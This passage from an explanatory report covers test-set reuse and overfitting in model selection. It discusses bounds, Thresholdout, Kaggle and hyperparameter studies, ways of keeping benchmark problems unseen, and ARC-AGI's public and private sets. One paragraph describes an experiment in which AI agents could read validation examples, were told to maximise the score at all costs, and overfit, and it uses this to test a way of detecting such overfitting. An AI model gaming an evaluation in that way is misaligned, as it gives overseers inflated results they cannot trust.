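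This calculation treats both sets as random samples. To estimate only how far this program's training score overstates its performance on new problems, we can treat the training score as a known number, which gives a standard error of 4.6 points. Ten routes in the same city provide less information than ten routes in different cities, so a split by family needs many families.

### Choosing among many candidates

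Choosing the candidate with the highest held-out score adds an upward bias that does not average out. Suppose 1,000 candidates each solve exactly half of all problems, and we compare them on 100 held-out problems. Each score has a standard error of 5 points. The highest of 1,000 independent scores is typically about 3.2 standard errors above the average, so the best candidate seems to solve about 66% of problems when it would solve 50% of new ones.

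Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound limit this effect, as they did for programs of different lengths. For K candidates and errors in either direction, setting 2Ke^(−2nε²) equal to an accepted failure probability d and solving for ε gives

ε = √[ln(2K/d) / (2n)]

With K = 1,000, n = 100 and d = 0.05, the limit is 0.23. The table shows how it changes with the numbers of candidates and problems.

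| Candidates compared | 100 problems | 1,000 problems | 10,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

This is the Occam bound with equal shares, so the limit depends on the number of programs but not on their length. The number has little effect, and comparing a million candidates instead of a thousand raises the limit by less than a third.

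### When each result shapes the next candidate

The bound assumes that the list of candidates is complete before anyone sees a held-out score. In practice, people look at one score and then decide what to try next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that this breaks the guarantee because the later candidates depend on the held-out data, so it is no longer a fresh sample for them.

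One way to repair the bound is to count every candidate that could have resulted. If each round reveals one bit, such as "better" or "worse", 50 rounds can produce up to 2⁵⁰ different final candidates. With 100 problems, the bound is 0.44, compared with 0.19 for 50 candidates listed in advance.

Dwork and colleagues showed in a simulation how an analyst can overfit to a holdout set. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label, so no model could have a true accuracy above 50%. The simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign and was strong enough on both sets. The model then predicted the label by a vote of the 500 attributes with the strongest training correlations. It scored over 63% on both sets. The holdout score was inflated because the analyst had used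 the holdout set to select attributes that correlated slightly with its labels by chance.

Their remedy is a procedure called Thresholdout, which the analyst queries instead of using the holdout set directly. It compares a model's scores on the training and holdout sets. If the scores are close, it returns the training score, which the analyst already knows, so the analyst learns only that the two are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. It can do this only a fixed number of times before it stops answering queries. In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, although the accuracy it reported could be off by up to 4 points. The number of queries it can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that few of them reveal overfitting.

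Without such protection, reusing a test set can greatly inflate scores. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) cite a known result for yes-or-no questions. If someone measures the accuracy of k models on the same n questions, choosing each model in light of earlier results, the score can at worst be inflated by an amount proportional to √(k/n). Feldman and colleagues proved that the possible inflation is smaller when each question has many possible answers.

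### Reuse in practice

Real competitions have shown much less overfitting than this worst case. Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, divides each test set into a public part and a private part. Entrants see their public scores throughout the contest, and the private scores decide the winner. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 contests. Contests had as many as 35,000 submissions, yet the differences that might reflect overfitting were typically under one percentage point.

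Roelofs and colleagues found larger gaps in five of the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy. In one, the public part differed systematically from the private part, and in three others, one part had only 90 to 209 examples. In the fifth, about 4,000 brain recordings came from just seven people, so the effective sample was tiny. They suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reports less reassuring results. It defines overtuning as a search ending with settings that do worse on test data than settings it had previously ranked best. Schneider and colleagues re-analysed tuning runs from seven studies, excluding those in which tuning had barely improved the test result at any point. About 60% of the remaining runs showed no overtuning, but about 10% ended with settings that did worse than the ones they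 started with. Chen and colleagues saw something similar in the search for Lion and called it meta-overfitting, but Schneider and colleagues use that term for any gap between validation and test error.

Small samples are risky, according to both studies. In one data set that Schneider and colleagues examined closely, using 5,000 examples instead of 500 nearly halved the odds of overtuning. Repeated cross-validation, which rotates the examples used for validation, reduced the odds by over a third compared with a single split. The smallest of these splits had 100 validation examples, while the most popular Kaggle contests had thousands or hundreds of thousands.

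The studies also measured different things. Roelofs and colleagues asked whether the public scores were roughly right, while Schneider and colleagues asked whether the search had picked the right settings. When several settings are nearly equal, an error of half a point can change which one scores highest.

They disagree more directly about what to do. Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes results more reliable, while Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout to limit that reuse. The holdout set in Dwork and colleagues' simulation had 10,000 examples, the minimum that Roelofs and colleagues suggest, so size alone doesn't protect a holdout set from a procedure that uses it heavily. An outer search over optimizers is closer to the risky cases, because it can make thousands of automatic comparisons and each whole problem counts as only one example.

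Setting problems aside also leaves less data for tuning. Schneider and colleagues cite a study by Lévesque in which using a separate set for the final selection made the results worse for this reason. With few problems, it may be better to combine the training and validation groups through cross-validation and keep only the sealed group separate.

### Why reuse often does little harm

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use description length to explain the mild results. They had AI agents improve machine-learning models on eight datasets, using validation scores as feedback. Another agent then summarised each improved method in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words), which left little room for details of the validation examples. A fresh agent tried to rebuild the model from the summary and the training data. In 38 of 41 cases, the rebuilt model's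 validation result was better than the original's or at most 5% worse.

Another test also supported the explanation. Agents could read the validation examples and were told to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. Fresh agents given 128-token summaries failed to reproduce the validation result for every one of those 38 checkpoints, but for only 6 of the other 64. A failed reproduction could therefore serve as a warning of overfitting when no unused test data remain.

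Bertran and colleagues also tried telling the agents only whether each model beat the best so far. On all eight datasets, the agents did at least as well as with numerical scores. This feedback makes it easier to prove a bound on the error, because it reveals only which attempts were improvements. With 50 attempts, at most seven improvements and 5,000 validation examples, there are about 14 million possible feedback sequences, and the bound is 4.7 points. Anyone running an outer search could easily adopt this rule.

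### Keeping the problems unseen

None of this helps if a language model's training data already contains the problems. There are four main ways to prevent that.

The organisers can keep the problems private, unlike those in SWE-bench Verified, whose fixes were public. It is best if they run the solver's code on their own computers, because anyone who receives a problem may keep a copy. But outsiders can't check private problems for mistakes, and published scores still leak information.

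Bertran and colleagues suggest testing on data collected after the model's training cutoff. This rules out recall of the exact problem, but only until a newer model comes out. A new problem may also be nearly the same as an old one.

Software can generate problems in any quantity, and *Continual-ARC* (2026) uses it to produce new instances of known puzzle rules. These make stored answers useless, but a solver can still use stored rules, so the benchmark also has a private set of new rules. For one of its tracks, the developers wrote 98 candidate rules, ran a solver for each on all 1,920 public puzzles from the first two ARC benchmarks, and dropped six whose solvers matched at least one puzzle. They eventually kept 50 rules.

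The last option is to write the test after the search ends, so the search can't have adapted to it. Recht and colleagues did this in 2019 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. According to Bertran and colleagues, accuracy dropped on the new images, but improvements on the old ones largely carried over. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls the ranking of ImageNet models remarkably consistent. However, Roelofs and colleagues note that new images may differ from the old ones in other ways, which makes it hard to say how much of a drop comes from overfitting.

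The strongest test of an outer search combines these methods by using new families of problems, written after the search has finished and run on the testers' own computers.

### The ARC puzzles

The grid puzzles on which CompressARC was tested show how such a system works over several years. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) lists four sets for ARC-AGI-2:

| Set | Puzzles | Who can see them | Main use |
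|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 1,000 | Anyone | Building solvers |
| Public evaluation | 120 | Anyone | Checking progress |
| Semi-private | 120 | Also sent to AI companies' servers | Testing commercial models |
| Private | 120 | A few trusted people | Deciding the competition |

*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) says that each solver in the annual competition runs without internet access for up to 12 hours, and that one run covers both hidden sets. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* says that entrants see standings from the semi-private set during the contest, while the private set decides the winners. The semi-private set therefore works like a validation set and the private one like a sealed set.

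*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a best private score of 24.03% for 2025. In 2026 the winner reached 91.25%, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85%. Leaked answers probably don't explain the increase, because the solvers ran offline.

Commercial models usually run on their makers' servers, so testing them means sending the semi-private puzzles to those companies. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the benchmarks, requires the companies not to retain the data and releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. It also compares public and semi-private scores, and for ARC-AGI-2 it accepts a submitted solver's result only if the two are within 3 points of each other.

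That is a narrow range for sets of 120 puzzles. If both sets were random samples and a solver had a true rate of 75%, the difference between its two scores would have a standard error of 5.6 points. Even without overfitting, that difference would fall outside the range more than half the time. ARC Prize matched the difficulty of the two sets, which reduces this variation. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, reports 76.1% on the public set and 72.9% on the semi-private one. Land suggests unstable servers and a privacy setting that disabled tools as possible reasons, besides a real loss on unseen puzzles, but a gap of this size could also be chance.

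A gap can also come from a difference in difficulty between the two sets. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the private games as significantly harder than the public ones and deliberately different in kind. ARC Prize's current policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones and allows a difference of 15 points. A system's gap is more informative when compared with other systems' gaps on the same sets.

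Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also depend heavily on the test conditions. All the frontier models tested at its launch in March 2026 scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the model scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard harness, and 99.9% with one that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% with a harness that preserves reasoning in this way. The hidden games differ from the public ones by design, so these scores are much better evidence of generalization than equally high scores on a random split would be.

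### When the held-out problems share a quirk

A small gap between training and held-out scores suggests that a system generalises only if the held-out problems are unseen and different enough from the training problems. ARC Prize warns that a narrowing gap between public and semi-private scores can mean that the semi-private puzzles have leaked. The gap also has to shrink as both scores approach 100%, so a narrowing gap is hardest to interpret for the best systems.

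Chollet and colleagues argue that a system can overfit a hidden set that hasn't leaked, if the hidden puzzles closely resemble the public ones and the system has trained on enough public data. They noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code in its reasoning, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although their prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This strongly suggests that ARC puzzles were well represented in its training data, but they can't say how much that raised its score. Whether this counts as overfitting depends on the purpose of the test. The model may really be good at new ARC puzzles, but that wouldn't show that it is as good at other kinds of puzzle.

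Benchmark functions for optimizers give a simple example of the problem. Suppose every function in a collection has its best point in the middle of the permitted range. An optimizer that always returns the middle scores 100% on both the training and held-out functions, so the gap between the two scores is zero, whether the functions are split at random or by family.

Shifting the test functions exposes methods that exploit central optima. Kůdela showed this for dozens of published methods in 2023, using a test that had already revealed the problem in earlier work. *A Prescription of Methodological Guidelines for Comparing Bio-inspired Optimization Algorithms* (2020) had named central optima as one of the most typical sources of bias. It lists Differential Evolution among the methods with versions that exploited them, although the version Kůdela tested showed no such bias. *Hybrid metaheuristics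 for architectural design optimization under small evaluation and wall-clock budgets* cites Kůdela's 2022 work in calling for shifted and rotated functions as a minimum standard. It points out that there is no reason for the best building design to lie in the middle of the ranges the designer chose.

An algorithm can do worse when the optimum is moved away from the centre even if it has no built-in pull towards the centre. *A Deep Dive into Effects of Structural Bias on CMA-ES Performance* (2024) tested variants of CMA-ES, a widely used search method, with the optimum in different places. All of them did best when it was in the centre, whatever kind of bias they had, so a central optimum may be easier to find. Kůdela's threshold of a tenfold increase in error allows for some drop of this kind.

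The shift also has to vary between functions. If designers shift every function by the same amount and then train an optimizer on them, the outer search can learn the new location as easily as the old one. Shifting each function by a different random amount prevents this, but it only removes a quirk that somebody has already noticed.
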